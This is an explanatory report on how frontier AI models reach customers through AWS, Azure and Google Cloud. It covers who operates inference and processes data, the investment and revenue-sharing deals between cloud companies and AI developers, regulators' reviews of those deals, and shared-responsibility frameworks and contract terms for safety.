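# How cloud platforms and AI developers distribute powerful models and divide responsibility for them

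## How does a model reach a customer through a cloud platform?

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable available at the time. A business can buy access to one from the company that trained it, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or through a cloud company from which the business already rents storage and computing power. The main cloud companies selling this access are Amazon (through Amazon Web Services, or AWS), Microsoft (Azure) and Google (Google Cloud).

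Anthropic drew 47 per cent of its 2025 revenue from Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, according to its filing for a share listing, as reported in CNA's *OpenAI to sell its top models on Google Cloud* (Reuters, 21 October 2026). OpenAI expanded to other clouds later, after its exclusive distribution arrangement with Microsoft ended in April 2026. Within six months, AWS was selling its models and Google had announced a preview.

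A buyer can now often reach the same model in several ways, sometimes on a single cloud. These routes differ in who runs the model and who handles its input and output text, and the invoice doesn't reliably show either.

### The parties and the terms

The *developer*, also called a lab, trains the model. The *platform* is the cloud company that offers the model to its customers. The *customer* is the organisation that buys access to the model and builds or runs something with it, and the *end user* is the person who uses what the customer has built. One company can hold two of these roles. Google, for example, develops the Gemini models and also runs a platform that sells Anthropic's Claude.

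A model consists of its *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run it. *Inference* is running a trained model to answer a request. On the routes described here, the customer uses the model through an API (application programming interface), an agreed format in which one program sends a request to another and receives a reply. The customer never receives the weights. Amazon Bedrock is a *managed model service*, meaning that AWS runs the models and sells access to them by request. Google Cloud describes its equivalent as a managed API that leaves the customer no infrastructure to set up.

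*Safeguards* are measures that limit harmful use, such as refusal training, filters and account checks. Some, such as safety classifiers that score requests or answers for signs of harm, are programs separate from the model's weights. In June 2026, AWS announced Claude Fable 5 for all customers and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group, and described Mythos 5 as the same model without the safety classifiers (AWS, 2026). A *usage policy* is the set of rules on permitted use that a developer or platform includes in its contract. Those contracts also name a *data processor*, the term in data-protection law for a company that handles personal data on a customer's behalf.

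### One request through Amazon Bedrock

Suppose a firm sells record-keeping software to hospitals and wants to add a button that drafts a discharge summary from a patient's notes. The firm is the customer, the nurse who presses the button is the end user, and the model is Claude.

Before customers can use the model, Anthropic delivers it to AWS, and AWS copies Anthropic's software into what it calls a Model Deployment Account. According to AWS's *Data protection*, each region where Bedrock operates has one such account per developer. The Bedrock team owns and runs these accounts, and the developers cannot access them.

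The request then goes through these steps:

1. **Sign-in.** The firm's software sends the notes and an instruction to Bedrock over an encrypted connection, with AWS credentials attached. AWS checks them against IAM (Identity and Access Management), the permission system that governs the firm's other AWS services. An administrator can let the summary feature call one model and nothing else.
2. **Filters.** If the firm has set up Guardrails, AWS's content filter, the filter checks the prompt before the model receives it. This is the firm's decision. AWS takes responsibility for the infrastructure and leaves the customer responsible for its content and its security settings. AWS also runs its own abuse detection, a matter for a later section.
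3. **Inference.** The model runs inside the deployment account and writes the summary. Because Anthropic has no access to the account, it sees neither the patient's notes nor the draft, nor Bedrock's logs.
4. **The answer.** Guardrails can check the draft as well. The text then returns to the firm's software, which shows it to the nurse. Whether a doctor must approve it is for the firm and the hospital to settle.
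5. **Logging.** CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, can record the call alongside the rest of the firm's AWS activity. AWS recommends that customers set this up.
6. **Billing.** AWS meters the usage and adds it to the firm's ordinary bill.

According to Amazon (2026), the same permissions, guardrails and logs apply to OpenAI's models on Bedrock. Amazon released these models in limited preview on 28 April 2026 and made GPT-6 Astra generally available on 8 September. Customers can use GPT-6 Astra without sharing data with OpenAI.

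### The same cloud, a different operator

In May 2026, Anthropic launched a second route on the same cloud, Claude Platform on AWS (InfoQ, 2026). The hospital firm would use the same AWS console, credentials and activity log, and the charges would appear on the same AWS bill. But the request takes a different path. An AWS gateway checks the credentials, creates a signed identity token and forwards the request to Anthropic, which runs the inference on its own infrastructure.

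According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, as of July 2026, the data may then leave AWS, and inference may run on Anthropic's primary cloud. The AWS region a customer picks determines which gateway the customer calls, but not where the model runs. A customer that wants inference to stay in the United States must request this separately and pay 1.1 times the standard price.

The contract also changes. At sign-up, the customer gives Anthropic its name, country and intended use, and accepts Anthropic's Commercial Terms of Service and Usage Policy. AWS also lists Anthropic's Data Processing Addendum as a governing document and requires the customer to authorise the transfer of its content to Anthropic. Anthropic names itself as the only data processor for prompts and answers, while AWS lists "Anthropic and AWS" as the data processor. These statements are compatible because Anthropic also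 says AWS processes billing and identity records.

Customers accept all this to get new features sooner. Anthropic ships most features on Claude Platform on AWS the day they reach its own API, whereas Bedrock follows AWS's release schedule and lacks some entirely, such as Agent Skills (packaged instructions and scripts for particular tasks). This is a bad trade for the hospital firm. AWS warns that Claude Platform on AWS falls outside its compliance programmes, including eligibility under HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health information, and leaves customers to do their own checks. In July Anthropic's own HIPAA-ready programme did not cover the service either, and Anthropic sent customers who needed that coverage to Bedrock. A firm that mistook the newer service for another AWS product would be sending patient notes to a different company, under a different contract, without the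 certifications it was relying on.

### Microsoft and Google

Anthropic operates Claude on Microsoft Foundry, Azure's catalogue of models, whether the model runs on Azure's machines or Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, as it stood in late November 2026, calls these two options "Hosted on Azure" and "Hosted on Anthropic". Azure hosts only some of the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, so a customer that wants Fable or Mythos must use the Anthropic-hosted option. Microsoft also names Anthropic as the operator of inference, the data processor and the party responsible for service levels under the Azure-hosted option.

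This is easy to miss because most other models in that catalogue work differently. Microsoft itself hosts the ordinary models that it sells by request and acts as the data processor for them. It also runs OpenAI's models on Azure, as InfoQ (2026) noted in July. A customer that switches from GPT to Claude in Foundry therefore changes operator as well as model.

Google sells Claude in two versions, labeled "Google managed" and "Anthropic managed". As of early November 2026, Google operates the "Google managed" service, governs its data handling, sets its quotas and sends the invoice, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. Google also sets its own retirement date for each model, which can differ from Anthropic's. The "Anthropic managed" version became generally available in late October, according to Google's *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice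 on Google Cloud* (Gerstenhaber, 2026). Anthropic runs this version, which differs from Claude Platform on AWS in one respect: inference runs on Google Cloud, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*.

As of 22 October 2026, neither OpenAI nor Google had published who operates OpenAI's models on Google Cloud from day to day, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026). The models entered private preview on 21 October on dedicated Google infrastructure, and Google says that prompts and answers stay within the customer's data boundary.

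### Direct purchase, subscriptions and built-in models

A customer can also buy directly from the developer. In a comparison of the routes for start-ups, AWS says that Anthropic operates its own direct API and that the data stays outside AWS. Claude Platform on AWS is similar to this route, except that customers log in and pay through AWS.

Some organisations want a finished application for their staff and don't plan to build their own. ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude Enterprise are examples, both sold by subscription. Developers can sell such applications through a cloud marketplace, an online shop where outside companies list software. Anthropic mentions customers who obtained Claude Enterprise through AWS Marketplace. The purchase goes through the cloud company, but the application is still the developer's. A developer's application can also use a model hosted on a cloud platform. Amazon,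 for example, lets customers set up ChatGPT Work, an OpenAI application, to use GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock.

A platform can also build the model into its own product, as Microsoft does with its Copilot assistants. The end user may not know which developer's model is answering, and the customer's contract is normally with Microsoft. Microsoft's page *Anthropic Models in Microsoft Online Services* describes two roles for Anthropic. As a *subprocessor*, Anthropic handles data for Microsoft under Microsoft's arrangements with the customer. For certain preview models that store customer data, Anthropic is an independent processor under its own commercial terms, and the customer must switch those models on separately.

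The table gives the position in the companies' documents and in press reports between July and November 2026.

| Route | Example | Who runs the model | Who processes prompts and answers | Whose contract applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct from the developer | Claude API | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's |
| Operated by the platform | Claude on Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS's service terms |
| | Claude on Google Cloud (Google managed) | Google | Google | Google Cloud's, plus terms accepted to enable Claude |
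| | OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft's |
| Operated by the developer, sold through the platform | Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic; AWS handles billing and identity data | Anthropic's, alongside AWS's customer agreement |
| | Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic, on Azure's machines or its own | Anthropic | Anthropic's, as seller on Azure Marketplace |
| | Claude on Google Cloud (Anthropic managed) | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's, through Google Cloud Marketplace |
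| Marketplace subscription | ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude Enterprise | The developer | The developer | The developer's, with marketplace terms for the purchase |
| Inside the platform's product | Copilot | Microsoft, or a developer on its behalf | Microsoft, with Anthropic as subprocessor for ordinary Claude models | Microsoft's; Anthropic's for preview models that store data |
| Operator not published | OpenAI models on Google Cloud (preview) | Not published | Not published | Bought through Google Cloud Marketplace |

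The last column is a simplification, because a developer's terms can still apply to its model on a service that the platform operates. Microsoft applies its own data and security commitments to the models it hosts, but each model's licence also governs the customer's use of it. On Google Cloud, a customer must accept terms of service before enabling Claude, and Google Cloud's *Request predictions with Claude models* warns that customers whose billing accounts belong to a reseller that Anthropic prohibits cannot enable it.

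### Why customers buy from the cloud they already use

A customer who buys a model through a cloud platform mostly saves administrative work rather than money. AWS charges the same for Claude Platform on AWS as Anthropic does for its own API, and Amazon says it matched OpenAI's rates when it brought GPT-5.6 to Bedrock in July 2026. The hospital firm has already decided which employees and programs may touch patient data and set those permissions in AWS, and its security team already reads AWS's logs. If it bought from a developer separately, it would have another set of keys to protect and another supplier to vet.

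Committed spending also gives customers a financial reason to buy through a cloud platform. Large customers often promise a cloud company a minimum sum over a fixed period in return for better prices. Suppose the firm has promised AWS $1 million this year and is on course to spend $800,000. If it must pay the difference anyway, buying $200,000 of Claude through AWS costs it nothing extra, while buying the same usage directly from Anthropic would be a new expense. Usage counts towards such commitments on Bedrock, on Claude Platform on AWS and, for eligible customers, in Foundry. It also counts in Google's preview of OpenAI's models, and Help Net Security's *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (2026) adds that this usage qualifies for a Google plan that lowers prices in return for a monthly commitment.

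Most of the testimony for these motives comes from companies that sell these services. Microsoft says most corporate AI projects stall over procurement, governance, networking and data, but it gives no figures, and the sellers chose the customers quoted in launch announcements. Anthropic's revenue share is firmer evidence that businesses buy models through cloud platforms, though it doesn't show how much of that buying is due to convenience and how much to committed spending.

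Data location is the reason with the clearest independent support, and here the operator matters as much as the cloud. When Claude became generally available in Foundry, InfoQ reported on objections from Europe, where a customer could call an address in Sweden and still have its request processed in the United States. Gregor Beuster, an engineer quoted by InfoQ, expected German companies to resist because Anthropic was the operator, and wrote that OpenAI's "Azure native" models were "much easier to get approved". InfoQ also pointed to the CLOUD Act, a law that lets US authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. This is a weak reason to prefer OpenAI's models on Azure, because Microsoft is an American company too. The stronger reason is that Azure offered a European data zone for OpenAI's models but not for Claude. In late November 2026, Anthropic still listed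 only global and US options for Foundry.

Google's service has a European option for Claude that keeps requests within the European Union and costs 10 per cent more than the global option. Customers that must keep their data in one particular region can use only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models on Google's single-region endpoints.

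## What do platforms and developers give each other?

Training and running frontier models costs more than developers could pay from their early sales. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have money, data centres and existing business customers. The developers have models that these companies want to sell and sometimes build into their own products. A platform may therefore own part of a developer, rent it computers, take a cut of its sales and compete with it.

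The companies keep most of the contracts confidential. They disclose some terms in announcements and securities filings, but several of the best-known figures come from unnamed sources.

### The terms and the incentives they create

*Equity* is part-ownership. A platform with shares in a developer gains when the developer's value rises, even if the sales that caused the rise were made through a rival cloud. Amazon's holding in Anthropic was worth roughly $74 billion on paper in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

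A *computing commitment* is a developer's promise to buy at least a set amount of cloud services over several years. The platform can build data centres for a known order, and the developer secures capacity that a competitor might otherwise take. But the developer owes the money even if its own sales are lower than expected, so it has a strong reason to keep sales growing.

Under a *revenue share*, one company pays another a percentage of its sales. A platform may keep a fee on each sale it handles, which gives it a reason to promote the model. It may instead negotiate a percentage of everything the developer sells, including sales through other clouds.

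A *licence* to the developer's technology lets the platform use the models in its own products. This makes the platform less dependent on the developer's goodwill and can help it build competing products.

*Exclusivity* stops the developer from selling through other clouds or running its work on them. Customers who want the model must use one platform, and the developer loses those who won't. *First release* is a weaker promise that new models will reach one cloud before the others. It matters mainly to customers who need the newest model immediately.

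### Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2025

Microsoft and OpenAI have used all of these terms. In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion, OpenAI agreed to move its services to Azure, and Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for commercialising new technology, according to Microsoft (2019). Greg Brockman of OpenAI said the company needed a lot of capital for computing, and that building a product to pay for it would change its focus. OpenAI chose to license some of its technology instead, GamesIndustry.biz reported. Fortune (2019) noted that some of the $1 billion might return to Microsoft as cloud purchases.

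Microsoft invested in OpenAI again in 2021, and in January 2023 it announced a further investment of several billion dollars. Azure would become the exclusive cloud for all of OpenAI's research, products and API services, and Microsoft planned to use OpenAI's models across its consumer and business products (Microsoft, 2023).

The companies loosened this arrangement in stages. In January 2025, Microsoft replaced its exclusivity on new computing capacity with a *right of first refusal*, meaning that OpenAI could go elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply the capacity. Microsoft also let OpenAI build its own capacity, mainly for research and training. OpenAI's API was still exclusive to Azure, and each company continued to pay the other a share of revenue (Microsoft, 2025).

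In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft supported the reorganisation and held about 27 per cent of the new company, a stake it valued at roughly $135 billion. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, and OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

Several of the October terms depended on *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a loosely defined point at which AI matches or exceeds human reasoning across a wide range of tasks. If OpenAI declared it had reached AGI, an independent panel would check the claim. Azure's exclusive right to the API would last until AGI, and the revenue share would last until the panel confirmed OpenAI's claim.

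Under the October terms, as Microsoft (2025) described them, its licence to OpenAI's technology covered model weights, model architecture and the code for running and adapting models. Microsoft could also now pursue AGI alone or with other partners, so OpenAI was in effect licensing its technology to a possible competitor. If Microsoft used that technology to pursue AGI before OpenAI declared AGI, limits on computing power would apply, though the companies set these far above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

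### The amendment of 27 April 2026

On 27 April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) published matching summaries of a new amendment. The table compares the published terms.

| Term | January 2025 | October 2025 | 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling OpenAI's API | Azure only | Azure only until AGI, except for US national security customers | Any cloud |
| First release | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Azure, with an exception |
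| Microsoft's licence | Through 2030 | Exclusive; models and products through 2032 | Non-exclusive; models and products through 2032 |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue | A share of revenue until a panel verifies AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap, whatever OpenAI's technology achieves |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | No change announced | None |

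Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, and Azure lost its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's API. In exchange, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026), Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue on the OpenAI products it resells. Microsoft kept its shares in OpenAI and remained its "primary cloud partner".

OpenAI also lost a possible early end to its payments. Under the October terms, they would have stopped once the panel verified AGI. Now they continue through 2030 unless they reach the cap first. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* reported that the amendment removed the AGI clause entirely, but the published summaries support only the claim that the payments no longer depend on technological progress. The summaries don't mention Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods,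 which under the October agreement were to end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first.

The promise to release OpenAI's products first on Azure is also vague. It applies unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what the products need. Read literally, this exception requires both an inability and a choice, although The Next Web paraphrased it as "cannot or chooses not to". The summaries also don't specify how long Azure's head start lasts.

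Neither company has published the percentage or the cap. The commonly quoted 20 per cent comes from CNBC's reporting, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) repeated. According to Quartz (2026), a source with knowledge of the deal told CNBC that the rate had not changed. The evidence for a $38 billion cap is weaker because it comes from a news aggregator's summary, Particle.news' *OpenAIMicrosoft Deal Caps Revenue Share at $38 Billion, Shifts to Non-Exclusive Licensing*. If both figures are right and every payment counts towards the cap, OpenAI would reach it after $190 billion of sales and owe Microsoft no revenue share on later sales.

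Microsoft's shares fell about 3 per cent on the day, The Next Web reported, which suggests that investors valued the exclusivity. But Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by then, also had a reason to let it find more customers. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that OpenAI accounted for 45 per cent of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion. OpenAI has a better chance of paying that bill if it can sell on every cloud.

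### Amazon, Google and the end of Azure's exclusivity

Amazon's agreement with OpenAI had strained the exclusivity two months earlier. On 27 February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which expanded its existing $38 billion contract with AWS by $100 billion over eight years. OpenAI also committed to use about 2 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. (A large nuclear power plant produces about 1 gigawatt.) According to OpenAI (2026), AWS became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running AI agents in businesses.

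Only $15 billion of the investment was due at the start. Amazon may buy the remaining $35 billion of shares at any time, and must buy them if OpenAI lists on a stock exchange or reaches a milestone omitted from the public filing. GeekWire found in the securities filings that this obligation expires at the end of 2028, or earlier if the companies' collaboration agreement ends. OpenAI could therefore lose a large investment if the distribution partnership failed. Outsiders can't judge how likely that is, because the collaboration agreement isn't public.

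When OpenAI signed with Amazon, Azure still had the exclusive right to provide OpenAI's *stateless* APIs. In a stateless exchange, a program sends a prompt, receives an answer and the connection ends. Amazon and OpenAI planned a *stateful* service, which would remember earlier work and keep track of a task across several systems. On the day of the deal, OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement with Microsoft that Azure would host any stateless calls arising from OpenAI's work with Amazon and would continue to host Frontier.

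That distinction is hard to apply. If an agent spends a week processing an insurance claim, the service as a whole is stateful, because it keeps a record of the documents read and the decisions made. But at each step, the agent may send a prompt to the model and receive an answer, which looks much like the exchange reserved for Azure.

In March, the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against Amazon and OpenAI over whether OpenAI could offer Frontier through AWS without breaking the Azure agreement (Reuters, *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports*, 2026). Amazon and OpenAI had said that they were building a system that worked around the Microsoft contract (Jackson, *Could Microsoft sue OpenAI over $50bn AI deal with Amazon?*, 2026). Microsoft said publicly that it was confident OpenAI would meet its obligations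 (Business Today, *Microsoft weighs legal action over OpenAI-AWS deal*, 2026). Microsoft never sued, and the April amendment removed the disputed restriction.

The limited preview on Bedrock opened on 28 April, the day after the amendment. It included the stateful service, now named Bedrock Managed Agents, with all inference running through Bedrock, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring*.

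OpenAI reached Google's customers more slowly. Foley noted that it had agreed to rent computing from Google in the summer of 2025, but its frontier models did not go on sale through Google Cloud until October 2026. Colleen Kapase, OpenAI's head of partnerships, told Haranas in November that the Google business consisted of a few pilots with a few customers (*OpenAI’s AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy*, 2026). She also said that one reason to sell through cloud platforms was that customers had already committed budgets to them.

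### Anthropic and its three clouds

Anthropic has taken investment from all three cloud companies that sell its models. In its first agreement with Anthropic, in 2023, Amazon committed to invest up to $4 billion. In return, Amazon and its customers got preferred access to Anthropic's technology, and Anthropic agreed to run its AI mainly on AWS and to buy thousands of Amazon's chips for training, according to Salzburger Nachrichten's *Amazon pumpt Milliarden in KI-Entwickler Anthropic*.

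The sums are now much larger. All but two of the figures in the table come from Anthropic's filing for a share listing, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the updated Google commitment, and AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives Microsoft's investment.

| Cloud company | Investment in Anthropic | Possible further investment | Anthropic's minimum spending | Limit on the investor's stake |
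|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $18 billion | Up to $15 billion, with conditions | $110 billion | 12 per cent |
| Google | About $23 billion | $20 billion, tied to performance targets | $121.3 billion | 14.99 per cent |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion, agreed in November 2025 | Not reported | $44.9 billion | Not reported |

Anthropic owes these minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, although Sean notes that it pays only as the cloud companies deliver that capacity. For Amazon and Google, the minimums are roughly three times what each has invested or may still invest in Anthropic under the commitments in the table, so most of the money must come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

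Many of Anthropic's largest customers have no long-term contract and could stop spending, while Anthropic has committed to billions of dollars in compute. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, argued that this mismatch could put heavy pressure on Anthropic's margins if demand slowed. Google's funding adds to the incentive to grow because Google can tie $30 billion of it to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

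### Where $100 of sales goes

In an invented example that combines these terms, a developer sells its model through one platform, which keeps 16 per cent of each sale. The developer has also promised to buy at least $40 of computing from that platform during the year.

| Customers spend | Platform's fee | Developer's computing bill | Total paid to the platform | Left for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
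| $100 | $16 | $40 | $56 | $44 |
| $50 | $8 | $40 | $48 | $2 |

When sales are $100, the platform receives more than half of what customers pay. If sales halve, the platform's receipts fall by only $8, while the developer has almost nothing left for its staff and other suppliers. The platform has to pay for chips, buildings and electricity, so its receipts aren't all profit.

Suppose the platform also bought $40 of new shares in the developer at the start of the year. The developer can use that $40 to pay its computing bill. The platform gets its cash back as cloud revenue and still owns the shares, but it must supply $40 of computing. Critics call such arrangements "circular deals". The term fits this example better than it fits Anthropic's larger commitments, which the platforms' investments could not cover.

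The 16 per cent fee in the example comes from Anthropic's accounts for 2025. The company paid about $351 million in distribution fees on $2.16 billion of sales through Amazon and Google, according to an analysis in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The rate may have risen since then. Anthropic's fees to channel partners, which include the cloud companies, grew by $2.7 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Sales through the clouds made up 48 per cent of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion. If all of that increase in fees went to the cloud companies, they took about 35 cents of each dollar of those sales. Other partners may have received some of the money, so the rate could be much lower.

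The computing bill in the example is, if anything, low. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, or about $55 for every $100 of revenue. That figure covers both training and inference, and some of the money went to suppliers other than the three clouds.

Microsoft can receive a share of the revenue when OpenAI sells through another company's cloud. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that their revenue share had always included revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers. At the reported rate of 20 per cent, a $100 sale on Amazon's Bedrock could bring Microsoft up to $20, on top of whatever Amazon keeps. The April summaries don't repeat this point, and the companies have not published how they count such a sale.

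### What competition authorities found

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide information. A year later, its staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* found that the platforms had received equity, revenue-sharing rights, and some rights to be consulted, to exercise control or to exclude rivals. The developers had agreed to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud.

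The staff thought that these terms could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and skilled engineers. They also warned that changing clouds could be costly for a developer, and that a platform could learn sensitive technical and business information unavailable to its rivals. The staff did not conclude that any of the companies had broken the law.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined whether the partnerships counted as mergers it could review. A partnership qualifies only if one company gains at least *material influence** over another's policy and the businesses pass a UK test of size or market share. In September 2024, the CMA decided that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic passed neither the size test nor the market-share test. Two months later, it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025, it concluded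 that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since acquired control, so there was no new merger to review.

The CMA ruled only on its own powers, so it never decided whether the terms harmed competition. Its decisions also came before the largest investments and computing commitments and the end of Azure's exclusivity. For both reasons, they are weak evidence that the present agreements are harmless. Anthropic said in its October 2026 filing that its ties to the cloud companies had attracted antitrust scrutiny and could attract more.

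The companies answer that these deals let new developers enter an expensive business and remain independent. OpenAI (2023) said Microsoft's investment would allow it to continue its independent research. Anthropic argues that selling through three clouds lets it reach customers at a scale any single organisation would struggle to match. Events since 2023 partly support these claims. OpenAI began with one exclusive cloud and now sells through several, and both developers compete with the companies that fund them. But the success of two well-funded developers doesn't resolve the FTC staff's concern about developers that have no such deal.

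Anthropic's filing also supports two of the staff's other concerns. The company told investors that moving its work to other providers would be "costly" and "time-consuming", and that the cloud companies can see its pricing and commercial terms. It also said they could favour their own models. Companies list risks broadly in such filings, so this does not show that any platform has misused its position. Amazon and Google can each waive the limit on their own stake in Anthropic, so these limits protect the company less than they seem to.

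## How do contracts and published frameworks divide the duty of safety?

Cloud companies and their customers were dividing security duties long before they traded in AI models. They use a *shared responsibility model*, a published table of which duties fall on the supplier and which on the customer. The supplier secures its buildings, machines and basic software, and the customer secures its own use of them. For example, AWS has to stop thieves from taking disks out of its data centres, and the hospital software firm has to make sure its patient database isn't open to the internet.

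The division of duties depends on how much the supplier runs. Microsoft explains that a company with its own data centre holds every duty, and that some pass to the supplier when the company moves to the cloud. With *infrastructure as a service*, the customer rents machines and runs its own software on them. With *platform as a service*, the supplier also runs the tools the customer builds on, as AWS does with Bedrock. With *software as a service*, the supplier runs a finished application such as Copilot, and the customer mainly decides who may use it and for what.

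A model can cause harm even when both sides have met all these duties. Claude could put the wrong dose in a discharge summary while AWS's machines are secure and the firm's permissions are correct. The older rule also does not cover the company that trained the model.

### Microsoft's three layers

Microsoft has extended the rule to AI by dividing a system into three layers, which its *Describe the shared responsibility model* defines briefly. The *platform* layer contains the model, the infrastructure it runs on and any built-in filters. The *application* layer is the software that connects to the model, including its data sources and plugins. The *usage* layer covers what people type, which policies apply to them and who oversees them. In the hospital example, these layers are roughly Claude on Bedrock, the summary button and the nurse.

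Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security. A customer that builds its own application on Azure must protect that application, for instance by inspecting what it sends to the model and what its plugins return. Microsoft advises customers to start with finished products such as Copilot, because these leave them the least to design and secure. The advice is sensible for a firm without AI specialists, but it also steers customers towards Microsoft's own applications.

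Microsoft's scheme divides responsibility between only two parties, the customer and an "AI provider". That suits OpenAI's models on Azure, which Microsoft runs itself with a built-in safety system. It suits Claude in Foundry less well, because Anthropic operates the model even when it runs on Azure's machines. The platform layer then has two suppliers, and the scheme doesn't separate their duties. Microsoft also describes responsibility for model design, tuning and integration on its platform services as shared with the customer. Calling it shared leaves unclear which of them must fix the model if tuning weakens its refusals.

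### CoSAI's five layers and eight roles

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS, approved a more detailed scheme, the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), on 26 May 2026. The framework adds one layer for data and another for the model's developer, and widens the usage layer to cover the rules of particular industries, such as health care and banking.

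| Layer | What it covers | Accountable parties |
|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Industry rules, staff training, policies on use | The organisation using the system |
| Information | Data, its classification and who may see it | The organisation and the model's developer |
| Application | Software built around the model, including agents | The application builder and the supplier of agent software |
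| Platform | Running the model and providing access to it | The platform and the model's developer |
| Model provider | Training data, model development and testing | The model's developer |

CoSAI then assigns duties to eight roles:

- the model provider, who trains and tests the model;
- the platform provider, who supplies computing power and access controls;
- the company serving the model, which runs it and returns its answers;
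- the data provider;
- the supplier of agent software;
- the application builder;
- the people who govern the system inside an organisation;
- the users.

One company can fill several roles. On Bedrock, AWS is the platform provider and also serves the model. The hospital software firm is the application builder, and the hospital employs the users and has to govern what they do.

CoSAI's central principle is that each component or activity should have exactly one accountable party, which must answer for the result even if others do some of the work. But CoSAI's own list, shown in the table, has two accountable parties for three of the five layers.

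The principle also stops applying when agents become more independent. CoSAI grades them from L0, where the system only supplies information, to L5, where it makes decisions across several domains and people review them afterwards. Up to L1, the user or the organisation is accountable for each action. At L2 and L3, where a person approves plans or watches the work, the application builder is accountable instead. From L4, where people handle only exceptions, the application builder and the supplier of agent software share accountability for the agent's behaviour. The organisation still sets the limits on what the agent may do alone.

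Another table, which sorts duties by type of cloud service, is harder to use because some of its labels conflict. For a customer that rents only machines, CoSAI marks every layer both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed". CoSAI defines the first label to mean that the customer is fully accountable and gets no default controls from the provider, and the second to mean that the customer inherits the provider's controls.

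These are faults in a first version and don't make the layers useless. The more important limit, which CoSAI acknowledges, is that its framework doesn't decide who pays when an accountable party fails. It leaves liability and remedies to law and contracts. CoSAI also noted that AWS had not published a shared responsibility model for AI at that time, so a Bedrock customer depends heavily on the contracts it has signed.

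### The contracts behind Claude on Bedrock

Four sets of terms apply when the hospital software firm uses Claude on Bedrock. The most general is the AWS Customer Agreement (version of 1 June 2026). In it, AWS promises "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help secure the customer's content against accidental or unlawful loss, access and disclosure. The customer must configure the services properly and back up its content. It is also responsible for all activity under its account, authorised or not, except to the extent that AWS's breach caused it. AWS provides the services "as is" and does not promise that they will be error-free.

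The AWS Service Terms override the Customer Agreement where the two conflict. In the version of 11 May 2026, output that a customer generates counts as the customer's content. The Customer Agreement makes customers responsible for their content, so the firm is responsible to AWS for a discharge summary that Claude wrote. AWS also rules out relying on its AI services alone for clinical decisions, and leaves the customer with any liability from such use. A doctor's approval of each summary therefore matters a good deal to the firm's legal position. ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents, recorded 11 important changes to these terms after May, and its latest captured version is dated 13 October 2026.

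The AWS Responsible AI Policy, dated 13 January 2025, covers third-party models as well as Amazon's own. It prohibits uses such as deception and deliberate evasion of safety filters. Customers who use AI for decisions about health, employment, credit or similar matters must assess the risks and arrange human oversight and testing. Customers and their end users are responsible for all "actions taken, and failures to take action" based on their use of the services. Nearly all of the policy's duties therefore fall on customers. AWS says in general terms that it is committed to developing safe AI services, but the policy does not commit it to testing another company's model before selling access to it.

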